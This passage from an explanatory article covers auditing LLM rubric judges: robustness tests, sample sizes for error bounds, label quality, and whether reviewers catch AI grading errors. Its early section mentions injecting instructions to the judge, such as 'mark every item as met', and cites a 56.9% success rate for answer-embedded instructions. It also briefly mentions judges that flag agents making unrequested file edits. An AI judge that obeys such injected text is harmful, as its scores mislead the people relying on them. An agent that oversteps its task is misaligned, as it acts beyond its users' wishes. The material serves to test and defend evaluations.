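- A paraphrase that keeps the content should leave the score unchanged.
- Padding should not raise it.
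- Removing a decisive reason should lose the credit for that reason.
- An invented authority should not earn credit.
- A different but defensible solution should keep its credit.
- An instruction to the judge, such as "mark every item as met", should have no effect.

These tests can expose a bad rubric as well as a bad judge. An empty reply has fewer than 200 words, so it meets item D of the dishwasher rubric and scores 2/12, even if the judge marks every item correctly. A reply that cites an invented manual meets item B, which asks only for a source, and gains 3 points if the judge doesn't recognize the invention as a false statement. The developer could fix both problems by giving credit for brevity only when the reply states the cause, and by requiring a source that exists.

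Another test concerns errors that follow from earlier ones. Suppose a reply wrongly identifies the heating element as the fault and then tells the user to replace it. The reply loses the points for item A, but the rubric doesn't specify whether a sensible next step for the wrong diagnosis earns the points for item C. German examination law forbids penalizing the same error twice, so *SoK* recommends that the examiner settle such cases beforehand. It reports that nobody has tested an automatic grader of legal answers on follow-on errors or alternative solutions.

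Passing the tests shows only that known attacks fail. One such attack, hiding instructions in an answer, succeeded in 56.9% of attempts on average across rubric-based graders in a study that *SoK* cites.

### How many marks to check

Suppose an auditor draws 300 marks at random, compares them with reliable labels and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $e$ at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

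$$(1-e)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an auditor checks 300 marks and finds no errors, the error rate is unlikely to be above about 1%. For a sample of $n$ marks without errors, this upper bound is approximately $3/n$. If the auditor finds one error in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and with three errors it is about 2.6%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a judge often makes several in the same reply. The auditor therefore learns less from checking all five marks on 60 replies than from checking one mark on each of 300. In the extreme case, where the judge gets all the marks in a reply right or all of them wrong, the 60 replies count as only 60 observations and the bound is about 5%.

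A judge can also have a low average error rate while marking one heavily weighted item badly. Suppose 10% of replies to the dishwasher question give the wrong cause, and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of those. It gets 3% of its marks on item A wrong. If it makes no other mistakes, its error rate over all five items is 0.6%, and a random sample of 300 marks will contain no errors about 16% of the time. But three in ten replies with the wrong cause get 5 points they don't deserve, which raises each of those replies' scores by 0.42.

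The sample misses this because it contains few relevant cases. About 60 of the 300 marks concern item A, and only about 6 of those are for replies with the wrong cause. Even if all six marks are correct, the false-accept rate could still be as high as 39%.

For each item, the auditor should sample "met" and "not met" marks separately, to check for false accepts and false rejects. Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 replies and marked item A as met in 9,000 of them. If the auditor checks 300 of these "met" marks and finds no errors, at most about 1% of the 9,000, or 90, are likely to be wrong. If the 1,000 "not met" marks are all correct, at most about 1,090 replies are likely to fail the item, and the judge accepted no more than 90 of them, or about 8%.

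Doing this for both kinds of mark on all five items takes 3,000 labels, though a program can check the word limit. Even if the error rate were 1% in every group, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten samples contained no errors by luck. Checking about 530 marks in each group would reduce that chance to about 5%. An auditor with less money could check the items with the highest weights this thoroughly and accept looser limits on the others.

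Published checks are often much smaller. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human reviewer checked ten runs for each of three judges that look for specific behaviours in AI agents, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The runs were chosen to include positive, negative and borderline cases. The researchers say the check could detect a badly miscalibrated judge but not tightly bound its error rate. Even with a random sample, ten correct verdicts out of ten would leave an upper bound of 26% on that rate.

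### When the human label is wrong

One of those judges agreed with the reviewer in only 7 of 10 runs. Its rubric counts any file edit made while answering a question, but the reviewer had ignored edits that seemed unimportant. The researchers therefore sided with the judge. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* also reports cases where the AI grader was right and the researchers were wrong, even after they had met to agree on the grade.

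The auditor should recheck the cases where the judge and the labeller disagree, and also some where they agree. Rechecking only disagreements can lower the judge's measured error rate but never raise it, because it misses the mistakes that the judge and the labeller share.

The item itself may be unclear. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, measures how closely human reviewers agree on each rubric dimension. When agreement is low, a team may take the wording to be ambiguous and revise the rubric before using the reviewers' scores. Ambiguity may also explain some of the errors that several judges repeated in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. That paper's sample includes 72 errors that several people labeled, and the labels were unanimous for only 10 of them.

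Labellers also need to work without seeing the judge's marks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators largely adopted a model's suggestions, raising the overlap between their labels and the model's by at least 40% at the usual threshold. All five annotators were significantly more likely to agree with the suggestions when the interface filled them in. An auditor who collected labels this way would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

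### Do item marks help people catch errors?

No one seems to have published an experiment that shows some reviewers a rubric judge's score alone, shows others the same score with item marks, and counts the errors each group catches. Several similar experiments have given mixed results.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's five answers. A list labelled each answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. Work with four correct answers deserved 8 out of 10 and work with one deserved 2, but the suggested grade was 5 in both cases. The researchers told some teachers that an AI had suggested the grade and others that a colleague had.

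| Suggested grade of 5 | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague | Average distance, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. If every teacher had either left it or corrected it fully, an average distance of 1.4 would mean nearly half left it unchanged. The AI label made a significant difference only when the grade was too harsh, adding 0.3 points to the distance after the researchers accounted for differences between teachers.

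Some teachers may have wanted to reward effort in the incorrect answers, which could explain part of the gap in the lenient case. All the teachers saw the item marks, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helped. It does show that people can see every mark and still not correct a total that contradicts them, an error a program would catch every time.

Experts did better at spotting individual wrong scores in a much smaller study. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with a judge's score and reasons for each of ten criteria. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They used the experts' ratings of agreement with the judge to measure how well the experts could tell 26 of these planted errors from correct scores. The AUC was 0.77, which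 means the experts agreed less with a randomly chosen planted error than with a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time.

This result probably overstates the experts' performance, because the researchers had warned them that the judge could be wrong and kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video. On scores that the researchers hadn't changed, the judge's help reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the reference scores were based partly on the judge's comments, so they may favour experts who followed its advice.

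The most useful comparison for designing a review is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), which asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, quoted evidence, and gave its reasoning and a verdict on each claim. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main analysis used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was low, and it judged about 60% of them correctly.

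People who saw the search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, about the same as people without help (61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

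Claim-by-claim verdicts with reasons are much like a rubric judge's marks, and the evidence is like its quoted passages. The results suggest that an auditor who wants reviewers to catch errors should give them the quotations and withhold the marks. Showing the marks may do less harm on ordinary items, where the judge is right more often. The benefit of showing the quotations may not last, though. In a later round, when the reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

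A follow-up covering more kinds of task also found that people gain mainly from correct suggestions. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the suggestions were correct, but only 5.3 points (not statistically significant) when they were wrong.

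People may also value explanations that barely help them. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) tested short sets of rules that summarize how a judge reaches its verdicts. Compared with a baseline, the rules improved users' understanding only marginally, but users rated them as significantly more useful. A reviewer's satisfaction with a rubric record is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer can find its errors. An auditor can test that ability directly by planting wrong marks in some records and counting how many the reviewer corrects.
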